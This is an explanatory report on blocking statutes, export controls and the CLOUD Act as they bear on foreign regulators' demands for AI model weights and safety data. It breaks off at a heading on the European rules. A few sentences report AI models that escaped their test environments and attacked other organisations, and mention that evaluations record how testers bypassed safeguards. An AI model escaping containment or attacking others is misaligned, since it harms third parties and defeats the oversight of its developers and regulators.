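# Blocking Statutes and National Refusals to Hand AI Model Weights and Safety Data to Foreign Authorities

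## What blocking statutes are and what foreign authorities ask of AI developers

A blocking statute is a law that forbids compliance with specified demands, orders or sanctions made under foreign law. Governments have passed such laws since the 1940s, mostly to keep company papers out of foreign courts and to shield trade from foreign sanctions. The best-known one in force, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran. No country appears to have passed one written for artificial intelligence, but blocking statutes are now relevant to AI developers because governments ask them for safety data and model weights that their home governments may want to keep in the country. Safety data consists of internal evaluation results, risk assessments, security records and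 incident logs. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that, with the code to run them, make up a working copy of a model.

The American developer Anthropic came close to a direct conflict of this kind in 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Accounts differ on whether ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, already had access. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) reports that the agency had used Mythos from the start of June, and Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have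 access after US order*, reports that the order cut it off. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic only proposed access in late May and that months of wrangling followed. The White House later eased the directive, and by September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, though not the newer Mythos 5.1.

Nobody had ordered Anthropic to give ENISA access. In May 2026 European regulators still depended on companies volunteering access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 2 August the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's 2024 AI Act, and it can now order a developer to open a model to its evaluators. If the June directive had still been in force when such an order arrived, Anthropic would have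 had to break either American law by obeying or European law by refusing. In-place inspection, where officials examine a model on systems the developer controls and take no copy away, would not have avoided this conflict, because a European official in Anthropic's San Francisco office is still a foreign national. So far no binding access order seems to have conflicted with a ban in the developer's home country.

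### Making law for conduct abroad and enforcing it there

Lawyers distinguish a state's power to make law from its power to compel compliance with it. On the power to make law, Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains that a state may regulate people, property or conduct abroad if it has a "genuine connection" with them. Such connections include the actor's nationality, a threat to the state's security and a substantial effect inside its borders. Many countries, for example, apply their competition law to foreign conduct that harms competition in their own markets.

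The power to enforce is much narrower. The Permanent Court of International Justice explained the distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927, after Turkey prosecuted a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas that killed people on a Turkish vessel. The judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces, held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. But the Court rejected France's argument that Turkey also needed a permissive rule to try, in Turkey, an act done elsewhere, and left states "a wide measure of discretion" in such cases.

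A Commission official may not enter a data centre in Virginia and copy files, but the Commission can pressure the developer to hand them over. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its annual sales, as the Greek outlet Newsit reported in *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Both measures affect the customers, contracts, subsidiaries and bank accounts that the developer already has in Europe, even if its records are in California. A country where the developer sells almost nothing may have the same right to demand the records, but little means of enforcing the demand.

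A regulator in this position would deny that its demand is extraterritorial. It would argue that the company chose to sell in its territory, and that one condition of selling there is letting the authorities examine the product. On this view, the duty attaches to the sale, so it applies wherever the company keeps its files. This is a respectable argument. States have long read the territorial principle "rather liberally", according to *The Concept of Jurisdiction in International Law* (2014). US officials who reject the Commission's reasoning are also rejecting something close to an American doctrine. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), which the Transnational Litigation Blog describes, the US Supreme Court held that the main American provision on securities fraud applies when the securities are bought or sold in the United States, wherever the fraud happened.

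The argument covers demands about the version of a model that Europeans use, but it is weaker for demands about a model the developer has never released or an accident during internal testing in another country. The Commission may already be close to such a case. Newsit, citing Bloomberg, reports that it may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic over models that escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, although the AI Act contains exemptions for research. An order to copy a file held in California also still requires someone to act there, where the US government can forbid it.

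International law does not settle which government must give way. The Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential American summary of the law, held that each state had to weigh its own interests against the other's. Its successor dropped that position because state practice did not support it. Courts may still weigh foreign interests out of comity, which means respect for another country's laws and interests when they conflict with those of the court's own country. But a company can be subject to two valid, conflicting commands with no higher rule that determines which one prevails.

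### Five instruments that people confuse

Governments can use several kinds of rule to stop a disclosure, and people tend to call all of them blocking statutes. Strictly, the term refers only to a law that bans compliance with a foreign authority's demand.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What it forbids or grants | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on compliance | People and companies under the home state's authority | Forbids them to obey specified foreign demands | Home authorities, through penalties |
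| Non-recognition rule | Home courts and agencies | Forbids them to enforce the foreign order; the company may still comply | Home courts, by turning away whoever asks for enforcement |
| Clawback | Whoever caused the loss or acted for them | Grants a right to recover at home what a foreign judgment or measure cost | The injured company, by suing |
| Transfer approval | Whoever holds the data | Forbids sending data to a foreign authority until a home authority agrees | The home authority that gives or withholds approval |
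| Export control | Whoever holds the listed item | Forbids sending listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons without a licence | The licensing authority, through penalties |

The European regulation of 1996 contains three of these in one text, which probably explains some of the confusion. Article 5 is the ban on compliance, whether direct or through a subsidiary. It binds any company incorporated in the Union, which would include the Irish subsidiary of an American developer. Member states set the penalties. A company that would suffer serious damage by refusing can ask for permission to comply. According to the European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?*, the Commission may grant it in "specific and duly motivated circumstances". None of this applies to AI today, because the ban covers only the laws listed in the regulation's annex. The Commission could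 add a foreign AI law to that annex unless the European Parliament or the Council objected.

Article 4 of the same regulation is a non-recognition rule, which affects a developer very differently from a ban. Under non-recognition alone, a developer that wants to keep selling abroad can hand over everything the foreign regulator asks for. A ban prevents this, but it lets the developer tell the foreign court that its own government forbade it to comply, which is the foreign compulsion defence. Conflict of Laws' *The Renaissance of the Blocking Statute* notes that American courts may excuse a company because of such pressure. The same article describes the European ban as a way to create counter-pressure at the expense of European companies. The company takes the punishment, and its government hopes that the other government will relent.

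The clawback provision in Article 6 lets the injured company recover its losses and legal costs from whoever caused them, if necessary through the seizure and sale of their assets in the EU. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The EU Blocking Statute and civil law liability* presumes that defendants would include private businesses that cut off a customer to comply with American sanctions, and finds that questions of liability remain largely unresolved in national courts. The remedy looks even weaker against a regulator's fine, because the defendant would be a foreign public body, and courts usually grant such bodies immunity for official acts.

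Whether a transfer needs approval depends on who will receive the data, and the rule need not name any foreign law. The developer must apply to the home authority first, which tells that authority what the foreign authority wants. The home authority can then approve the application, refuse it, or delay a decision until the foreign deadline passes.

Export controls have a different purpose. They apply to an item and its recipient, whether that recipient is a regulator, a customer or an employee, and even if nobody has demanded anything. The June directive was an export control, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it an escalation in the American use of such controls. It could have stopped a European evaluator as surely as a ban on compliance, although no European demand had prompted it. It would have done less to stop a European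 request for documents, because an incident log containing no controlled technology could normally be exported freely.

Governments sometimes ask developers to withhold models from foreign authorities without legally requiring it. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic appears to have complied, Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI is a government body that tests advanced models by agreement with developers, so withholding them carried no legal penalty. A company that refused a binding foreign order because of such a request would be in a worse position, because it could not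 argue that its own government had compelled it to refuse.

### What an authority can demand

Documentation is the least sensitive material that foreign authorities request. It describes how a developer built, tested and secured a model, and the developer often wrote it for outsiders. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, started with documentation when it made its first formal requests in late August 2026. It asked some developers about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market, and asked more than 30 others for summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

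Evaluation results are more sensitive because they record what a model did under adversarial testing, including how testers got past its safeguards. A good description of a bypass gives readers most of what they need to reproduce it. Anthropic understood the American directive of June to be based on a report of such a bypass.

Incident logs record what went wrong and who was harmed. In early November 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had broken out of their test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting individual incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened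 in Europe. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, which suggests that a complete log may not exist.

An authority can use a model through an interface without receiving a copy of it. Evaluators send requests to the developer's servers and read the answers. The developer can keep its safeguards in place, watch for misuse, and end the arrangement at any time. Internal access removes much of that control. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, evaluators may receive every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and may inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. The Commission may also require the developer to turn off any logging that would track the evaluators' activity.

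The most demanding request is for a copy of the weights. The regulation names "access to model weights", which an evaluator could have on the developer's own machines, whereas a copy would put the weights on a government's machines. The order of the list is only rough, because a log that describes an unrepaired security hole could do more damage than a month of supervised use through an interface.

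### Why weights are not like documents

Someone who reads an evaluation report learns what a model can do but would still have to build one, while someone who receives the weights, the code and enough computers to run them has the model without the expense of training it. They can copy it as fast as any other large file and remove its safeguards with further training. Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch misuse of Fable, and that monitoring would not detect misuse of a copy running on someone else's machines.

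Weights also can't be recalled once a foreign authority has a copy. Anthropic could comply with the American directive by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because its customers reached them through systems it controlled. If ENISA had held its own copy of Mythos, neither Anthropic nor the US government could have disabled it. Even if ENISA had agreed to delete the file, nobody could have proved that no other copy remained.

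Documents can also leak, and a leak can't be undone, but authorities have ways to protect secret papers. Under the implementing regulation, a company can mark its business secrets, and the Commission can redact them or show the full text only to named outside lawyers and experts. No one can reliably redact a dangerous ability from a file of weights, because it is spread across billions of numbers. A home government might reasonably let test reports go to Brussels and still refuse to send the weights, so a law that treats both as "records" would apply the wrong rule to one of them.

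All this assumes that the weights are secret, but some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Refusing to hand over these open-weight models is pointless because the foreign regulator can download them too. Future models may not be open, however. After the June directive, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open weights.

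A developer that publishes a model's weights can still keep its safety data as secret as any other developer can. A regulator can run its own tests on the published weights, but it cannot learn from them what the developer's testers found before release, what warnings staff raised, or how many incidents the company has logged since. A ban on complying with foreign demands could still keep those records from a foreign authority.

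## Laws against American subpoenas and sanctions, 1947 to 2021

Most of the early blocking statutes responded to American lawyers and investigators, who used US antitrust law against agreements made abroad. US procedure also gives each side in a lawsuit unusually wide rights to obtain the other's papers before trial, in a stage called discovery. A company must hand over relevant material even if the court could never admit it as evidence. In much of Europe, judges collect the evidence. *Court-Ordered Law Breaking* (Sant, 2015) compares the resentment of American discovery there with how Americans might react if foreign police set up in the United States.

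### Laws that kept company papers at home

Ontario passed one of the first of these laws in 1947, after an American grand jury demanded records from Canadian paper companies. The current version, the *Business Records Protection Act* (1990), prohibits anyone from sending business records out of the province because an outside court, agency or legislature requires it. The Attorney General, or anyone with an interest in the business, can ask a court to make a person promise not to send the records. Someone who has notice of that application and sends them anyway risks a year in prison.

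The Act covers material "in any way relating to any business carried on in Ontario". Read literally, it already prohibits a Toronto AI developer from sending its test results to the AI Office on the Commission's orders. But companies may send papers to a foreign head office if they do so as a regular practice, and a foreign authority can then demand them from the head office. This exception would leave the Toronto laboratory of an American developer with little protection.

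A dispute about uranium led other governments to act. In 1972 producers from Canada, Australia, South Africa, France and Britain agreed to fix prices and share out markets outside the United States, and the Canadian government helped to organise the cartel. Prices rose several times over. Westinghouse, an American reactor manufacturer that had promised its customers uranium at fixed prices, could not deliver and sued the producers in 1976. Most of the evidence was abroad. That year Canada issued regulations forbidding anyone to release papers about uranium dealings. The government was protecting itself as well as its mining companies, since the papers recorded its own part in the cartel. Australia passed a similar law. In *Rio Tinto Zinc v. Westinghouse*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to help Westinghouse get evidence from a British company.

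American judges disagreed about how to respond. In 1977 a federal appeals court overturned a contempt order against Rio Algom, a producer whose papers were in Canada, because the company had tried in good faith to get permission to release them. Two years later a judge in Chicago ordered other producers to hand over their papers despite the foreign bans.

France passed a law in 1968 to protect its shipping companies from foreign inquiries, and widened it in July 1980. The wider law, reproduced by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale et al. v. United States District Court* (1987), forbids anyone to request, seek or disclose "economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical" information for use as evidence in foreign court or administrative proceedings. Anyone who receives such a request must tell the minister. A separate article forbids giving foreign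 authorities sensitive information that could harm French state interests (Skadden, 2024). The maximum penalty is six months in prison and a fine of 18,000 euros, according to Alerion's *Strengthening of the French Blocking Statute*.

The French ban allows disclosures made under treaties, so its main effect is to make foreigners request information through official channels. The most important channel is the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, under which a court in one country asks an authority in another to collect evidence for a civil or commercial case. A regulator's inquiry into an AI model may not count as such a case. Safety evaluations are plainly technical information, so a French developer such as Mistral would risk prosecution if it sent them directly to an American agency as evidence for an investigation.

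Britain chose a different design. The UK Parliament's *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980* bans nothing until a minister issues a direction. The minister can forbid companies to obey foreign measures that regulate international trade and threaten British trading interests. The minister can also forbid anyone in the UK to give a foreign authority commercial documents held outside that authority's country, on any of these grounds:

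- The demand infringes British jurisdiction or prejudices British sovereignty.
- Compliance would harm national security or relations with another government.
- The authority wants the documents for something other than civil or criminal proceedings that have already begun.
- The demand asks what documents a person has, or asks for documents without specifying each one.

Ministers could use this Act for AI without new legislation. If a foreign regulator is still gathering information and has not begun civil or criminal proceedings, a minister would not have to show any harm to security before forbidding a British company such as Google DeepMind to comply. The Act also defines a document to include "any record or device by means of which material is recorded or stored", which seems to cover a drive that holds model weights. No minister appears to have tried this, and a direction to Google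 DeepMind would not stop its American parent from handing over its own copy.

Disobeying a direction is punishable by a fine, which has no fixed maximum in the higher courts. Foreign citizens and companies commit no offence by what they do outside the UK. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, anyone other than the minister needs the Attorney General's consent to prosecute, which lets the government decide how strictly to enforce the law in each case.

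The Act also has a clawback for antitrust cases, in which American courts triple the damages. A British company that has paid them can sue in Britain for the amount above the actual loss. If the American court finds a loss of $10 million and awards $30 million, the company can recover $20 million. It cannot do so if its principal place of business was in the United States, or if the case concerned business it did only there. The clawback covers only multiplied damages, so a developer could not use it to recover an ordinary regulatory fine.

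Canada's Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act of 1984 gave the Attorney General similar powers over records, foreign trade measures and antitrust judgments. Its long title begins with the production of records for foreign tribunals, and the government issued no order under the Act about American measures until 1990, although people often describe the Act as a reply to the American embargo on Cuba.

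### How American courts responded

The US Supreme Court dealt with a foreign secrecy law before most of these statutes existed. Société Internationale, a Swiss holding company, sued to recover property that the US government had seized during the Second World War. The government asked for the records of a Swiss bank, and the Swiss authorities forbade their release. When the company failed to produce all of them, the trial judge dismissed its claim.

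In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the judge had the power to order production but should not have dismissed the claim, because the company had tried to comply and Swiss law had prevented it. In a passage that Sant quotes, the Court called fear of prosecution "a weighty excuse for nonproduction". The trial judge could still draw conclusions against the company from the missing records. In applying the foreign compulsion defence, courts have since considered separately whether to order a company to break foreign law and whether to punish it for refusing.

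The US Supreme Court considered the French law in 1987. Two aircraft makers owned by the French state had sold a plane that crashed in Iowa, and the plaintiffs wanted design documents from France. The companies replied that French law required the plaintiffs to use the Hague Evidence Convention. All nine justices agreed that the Convention was not the only lawful way to get evidence from abroad, and five of them let trial judges decide in each case whether to use it.

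The majority also held that a blocking statute does not take away an American court's power to order production. A judge should consider such a law only so far as its terms and its enforcement identify an interest in keeping "specific kinds of material" secret. That reasoning weakens a law like the French one, which covers almost all business information. A law confined to model weights would do better because it would show the judge what the foreign government wanted to protect.

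The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that foreign companies that had chosen to sell planes in the United States should compete there under the same legal burdens as American manufacturers, even if they disliked American procedure. The European Commission uses the same reasoning to argue for inspecting AI models sold in Europe.

The majority declined to set rules but listed five factors from a draft of the Restatement (Third). Lower courts turned the list into a test, and many also weighed the hardship to the company and its good faith. Sant counted how judges had applied the five factors in rulings from 1987 to 2014. The table compares those counts with *In re: Sealed Case* (2019), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld contempt fines against three Chinese banks.

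| Factor | Rulings that found it favoured production, in Sant's count | How the courts applied it to the Chinese banks |
|---|---|---|
| How important the information is to the case | At least 80% | For production: the records were the foundation of the investigation |
| How specific the request is | Thirteen for every one against | For production: named accounts and a fixed period |
| Whether the information originated in the United States | 6% | Against production: it originated abroad |
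| Whether there is another way to get it | 46 of 54 | For production: China had rarely answered treaty requests |
| Which country's interests would suffer more | 42 of 52 | For production: stopping North Korea's nuclear programme outweighed bank secrecy |
| Hardship to the company | Not counted | Slightly against production: penalties in China were likely but small |
| Good faith of the company | Not counted | Against production: the US government accepted that the banks had acted in good faith |

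### The Chinese banks

In December 2017, American investigators demanded five years of a Chinese front company's records from three Chinese banks. They believed the company had used the banks' accounts in the United States to move money for a North Korean state entity, but they did not suspect the banks themselves. Zagaris (2019), citing earlier reports, names the banks as the Bank of Communications, China Merchants Bank and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank. Chinese law forbade the banks to release the records unless the United States requested them through a treaty on criminal evidence. China's Ministry of Justice wrote to the trial judge promising to deal promptly with such a request.

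The US government refused to request the records from China. Over ten years it had sent China fifty requests for bank records and received nothing in thirty-five cases. It considered most of the fifteen replies late or inadequate. The judge accepted that another request would probably fail and ordered the banks to produce the records. When they still refused, the judge fined each bank $50,000 a day but suspended the fines during the appeal.

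On hardship, the judge found no case in which China had severely punished a state-owned company for obeying a foreign court, and thought China was unlikely to start with banks it largely owned. This weakened the banks' foreign compulsion defence. Under the current Restatement, which the D.C. Circuit quoted, a court may excuse a company that acted in good faith to avoid the conflict and would probably suffer "severe sanctions" for breaking the foreign law. The banks could show good faith, but not that China was likely to punish them severely. The D.C. Circuit added that good faith is not a defence to civil contempt, which is meant to make someone comply.

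In 1987 the same appeals court had excused a foreign bank that, like the Chinese banks, was state-owned, had done nothing wrong and could not obey without breaking the law where its records were kept. But the 1987 case was an ordinary criminal investigation, and the bank's manager could testify about much of what the grand jury wanted. The 2019 judges called the Chinese banks' case "a hard call" and left it to the trial judge, who had given most weight to national security. A company therefore cannot know in advance whether its home country's law will protect it.

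The third bank had no branch in the United States, but it needed an account at an American bank to handle dollars, and the court held that this account was enough to bring it under American jurisdiction. The daily fine would come to about $18 million a year, which a large bank could afford. Losing access to dollars would be far worse, and the law under which the government had demanded this bank's records allows it to order American banks to close such accounts. The Justice Department had not sought such an order by August 2019, according to Freshfields' *Banks face difficult decisions on compliance with US subpoenas for records located abroad* (2019). Foreign AI developers that depend on American customers or cloud providers are exposed in a similar way.

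### How often courts excuse a company

Sant argues that the counts show bias in favour of American procedure. The four factors that depend on judgment almost always favour production, while the only one that leaves judges little room for opinion, where the information came from, almost always favours the foreign law. One court treated a request for hundreds of thousands of emails as specific. Others counted the American interest in deciding lawsuits fully and fairly in favour of production, though that interest exists in every lawsuit. Judges also seemed more willing to respect the laws of Western countries than of other countries, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

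The evidence for the bias is fairly strong, but the figures do not show how often courts excuse a company altogether. They count findings on separate factors and leave out settled disputes and rulings that used a different test. Sant had also litigated such a case. Still, other lawyers describe the same tendency. ArentFox Schiff's *Foreign Blocking Statutes and Cross-Border Discovery* says that American courts "overwhelmingly" require production. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* reports that federal trial courts never make the parties to a lawsuit use the Hague Convention to get foreign evidence from each other. It adds that judges call the Convention slow without having used it enough to know.

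In the first ten years after the 1987 judgment, Sant found two rulings that applied the five factors to a request to break foreign law. In the ten years to 2014, there were fifty. According to Sant, some litigants request documents they do not need because an opponent who must break one country's law or another's may prefer to settle.

An American agency that wanted an incident log from a foreign AI developer after a serious accident would probably win under this test, because the log would be important, the agency could describe it exactly, and nobody else would have it. Weights would be harder to obtain, because the agency could learn much of what it needed by testing the model on the developer's own systems, and the developer's government could claim a security interest of its own. This test does not bind the European Commission. An American developer that defied the Commission because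 of a US export directive would need a defense under EU law.

### Whether enforcement in France made a difference

American judges often ask whether the foreign government enforces its own law. In a 2014 case that Sant describes, a New York judge ordered a company to break the laws of France, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. The judge wrote that a country that truly valued such a law "will prosecute its citizens for so complying". France is a useful test of this claim because it prosecuted someone once and later changed its procedure without raising the penalties.

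Saffroy and Bastien count one case in which France enforced the law (*French Blocking Statute, a revival*, 2023). In December 2007 the Cour de cassation, the country's highest criminal court, upheld a fine of 10,000 euros on a French lawyer who had misled a former director of an insurance company to get information for a lawsuit in California. The conviction showed that the law could still be enforced, but because the lawyer had used deception, it is little evidence of the risk to a company that openly obeys an American court order. Four years after the ruling, Hogan Lovells found that American courts still gave the French law little deference. The Law Gazette points out that French criminal investigations are secret, so there may be prosecutions that nobody outside France knows about.

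French politicians wanted a stronger blocking statute. In 2016, after the engineering company Alstom had paid a large American penalty for bribery, the National Assembly set up a task force on the reach of US law, according to *The French Blocking Statute and Cross-Border Discovery*. In 2019 Raphaël Gauvain, a member of parliament, called for better procedures and heavier penalties. Hausfeld's *Document production under the lens* (2022) reports that the government adopted the procedural changes.

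Under a decree of 18 February 2022, companies that receive a foreign demand must contact SISSE, an office of the economy ministry that helps them respond (Jones Day, *France Adopts a New Decree Reinforcing the Effectiveness of the French Blocking Statute*, 2022). A company can now show a foreign judge an official opinion about its own documents. Before, it could only cite a law that France rarely enforced.

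A few judges have responded. In March 2024 a California court ordered both sides in *Pitt v Jolie* to use the Hague Convention after SISSE had given its opinion, the Law Gazette reports, and a Scottish court also used the Convention a year later. ArentFox Schiff describes a Delaware court that let the French media group Vivendi try to comply with French law first. Both American cases were in state courts, so they do not contradict the Transnational Litigation Blog's claim about federal courts.

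These cases suggest that a government's involvement in a particular dispute can help even when it punishes nobody. There are too few of them to show more, and an urgent criminal or safety investigation might not be able to wait for official channels as private business disputes usually can. Most French companies do not seem to feel bound by the blocking statute. Chambers' *Collective Redress and Class Actions* (2025) reports that many weigh the risk of breaking French law against the risk of defying the American order, and then obey the order.

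### The European ban on obeying American sanctions

American sanctions led to a second group of blocking laws. In 1996 Congress passed the Helms-Burton Act, which lets Americans whose property Cuba confiscated sue foreign companies that use it. Congress also passed an act that year penalising foreign investment in Iranian and Libyan oil and gas. The Council of the European Union responded that November by adopting Regulation 2271/96. The regulation has stayed in force, although some accounts describe it as a proposal that governments dropped after a settlement with Washington. That settlement concerned the EU's separate complaint at the World Trade Organization.

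In 2018, the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions that also threatened foreign companies. The Commission added those sanctions to the regulation's annex, with effect from 7 August. From then on, a European company broke EU law if it left Iran because of the American sanctions, though it could still leave because business was bad.

Many companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project there, having explained in May that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. British Airways and Air France stopped flying to Tehran that September and gave commercial reasons, which the ban allowed. In early 2019 France, Germany and the UK founded INSTEX, a company to handle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

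The Court of Justice of the European Union explained the ban's requirements in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*, decided in December 2021. Telekom Deutschland had ended its contracts with the Hamburg branch of an Iranian state bank just after the United States restored its sanctions on the bank. The contracts were worth little, while Telekom's parent group, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States.

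The Court held that the ban applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything. A company may normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was obeying American sanctions, the company must prove that it had another reason. If it cannot, a national court can cancel the termination, but must first weigh the purpose of the regulation against the losses the company would suffer, and consider whether the company had asked the Commission for permission to comply.

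The judgment made the ban easier to enforce against small or careless companies, but it let large ones seek to be excused. The more a company depends on the American market, the more easily it can show that obeying European law would cost it too much. If the EU ever forbade an American AI developer's Irish subsidiary to obey an American AI rule, the subsidiary would have an even better argument than Telekom. It would also have little control over whether the rule was followed, because its parent company controls the models.

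Britain kept the same ban after it left the EU. Companies must report within 30 days if the listed sanctions affect them, and need a minister's permission even to ask the American authorities for a licence, according to the UK government's guidance *Protection of Trading Interests* (2023). The ban binds the British subsidiary of an American company but not a British branch, which is legally part of its parent. An American developer could therefore escape a similar ban on AI disclosures by running its London office as a branch. China's 2021 rules also resemble the European regulation, and China issued its first order under them in 2026.

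### Bargaining power when companies disobey

A blocking statute can benefit a government even if companies often break it. The statute turns a company's dispute with a foreign authority into a dispute between governments, and every demand then strains diplomatic relations. It can also help the company negotiate a narrower request, because the risk of prosecution at home is a stronger reason than reluctance. The foreign authority has to believe that the risk is real, so this advantage depends partly on enforcement.

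The best example dates from 1982, when the Reagan administration extended American export controls to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to stop them from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. The British trade secretary used the 1980 Act to forbid four companies to comply, and the French government ordered its own companies to deliver. Companies in both countries shipped equipment. The administration punished several of them, then lifted the controls in November after talks with its allies.

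Those companies obeyed because their governments had given them direct orders in a dispute that ministers were fighting openly. They could also do so because the turbines for the pipeline were in European factories. No European government has that kind of control over weights stored in California, so the same tactic would probably fail against the American directive of June 2026.

The UK government used the Act again in June 1983, during litigation over the collapse of Laker Airways. *The Protection of Trading Interests (US Antitrust Measures) Order 1983* declared that American antitrust measures were damaging British trading interests.

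The Cuban dispute is weaker evidence that blocking statutes work. American presidents suspended the right to sue under Helms-Burton every six months until 2019, which spared European companies most of the lawsuits they had feared. But President Clinton first suspended it in July 1996, four months before the EU adopted its regulation, so the regulation may have helped to keep the suspensions going but cannot have started them. The EU's complaint at the World Trade Organization also put pressure on Washington. When the Trump administration restored the Iran sanctions in 2018, the same regulation brought European companies no comparable relief.

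Refusal can also win over part of the other government. Arab Bank, a Jordanian bank, withheld customer records from Americans who were suing it over terrorist attacks, because Jordanian and Lebanese law forbade it to release them. The trial judge imposed sanctions on the bank. Sant reports that Jordan then filed its first brief in an American court, and its prime minister protested to the US Secretary of State. The US government told the Supreme Court that the lower courts had given "insufficient weight" to foreign governments' interests in enforcing their own laws. But the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2014, and the bank went to trial with the sanctions still in place.

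## Requests for data stored in another country, 2013 to 2026

Legislators wrote the older blocking statutes for paper records, which somebody had to copy and carry across a border. Companies now keep most records on servers, and an employee in one country can often open a file stored in another. Governments disagree about whether the right to demand that file should depend on where the server is or on who can open the file.

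### The Microsoft warrant and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013, American agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company kept only in a data centre in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over. Two judges in New York upheld the warrant, and one held Microsoft in contempt (U.S. Supreme Court, 2018). In 2016 a federal appeals court reversed them, ruling that the law behind the warrant, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, did not apply to emails stored abroad.

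Microsoft's defence depended on the reach of an American statute rather than on any Irish ban, so Congress could defeat it by changing the statute. Congress did this on 23 March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The government obtained a new warrant under the new law, and on 17 April the Court declared the dispute moot and set aside the earlier judgment.

The U.S. *CLOUD Act* (2018) requires providers of communication and remote computing services to hand over messages and customer records in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the servers are abroad. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) notes that the Act left the people affected unsure how the rules worked. Congress did not define "control". In civil lawsuits, where the phrase is common, some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to a file, and others ask whether it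 could get the file in practice. The difference would matter to a European AI developer if engineers at its San Francisco subsidiary could download files from its servers in Paris but the subsidiary had no legal right to them.

The Act covers users' conversations with a chatbot if the developer counts as a provider, which seems likely. A developer's own weights are neither a customer's messages nor records about a customer. But a developer that rents storage from an American cloud company is itself a customer, so its stored files might fall within the Act. If they do, American investigators could serve a warrant on the cloud company for a French developer's files in Frankfurt, though no court seems to have tested this reading for weights. The investigators would need evidence of a crime, so a safety regulator that only wanted to examine a model could not use this route.

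The cloud company has a limited right to object. Within 14 days it can ask a court to cancel or narrow a demand for the contents of messages, if it reasonably believes two things:

- The customer is not American and does not live in the United States.
- Handing over the data would risk breaking the law of a foreign government that has a data agreement with Washington and gives providers similar rights to object.

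The court then weighs the two countries' interests, using factors much like the comity factors American judges already applied to paper records. In the meantime, the provider must preserve the data but need not produce it unless the court finds an emergency. If the foreign government has no agreement, the provider can rely only on the older case law, under which judges have usually ordered production. Britain has an agreement and France does not, so French law gives a provider a weaker objection in an American court than British law does.

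### Agreements that allow direct requests

Congress had a reason to offer such agreements, because American law also kept foreign governments from getting data. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids American providers to give the contents of messages to a foreign authority, so it worked much like a blocking statute for the world's largest email and cloud companies. Foreign police had to send a formal request through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government collects evidence for another. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* acknowledges that the growing number of requests had slowed responses.

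Under a CLOUD Act agreement, police in the partner country can send their own country's orders directly to an American provider, and the provider may comply without breaking American law. In return, the partner must remove its own legal obstacles to American orders. Britain signed an agreement in 2019 and Australia in 2021. These agreements took effect in October 2022 and January 2024, according to PolicyRisk, which lists Canada and the EU as still negotiating. A report by Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, BSIA (2026), cites American figures showing that Britain sent more than 20,000 direct requests in two years, mostly to intercept communications.

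CLOUD Act agreements would not help a foreign AI regulator that wanted an American developer's safety data. An order must concern serious crime and identify a specific person, account or device. It must not target an American, which under the Act includes any company incorporated in the United States. An order from AISI for Anthropic's evaluation records would fail because it would not concern serious crime and would target an American company. The US government can also declare that an agreement does not apply to a particular order.

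The United States lifted part of its own ban in exchange for access to data stored abroad and rules on what its partners could request. Governments could make a similar arrangement for AI incidents, but they would need new terms because the current ones exclude the companies that hold most of the relevant records.

### The European rules

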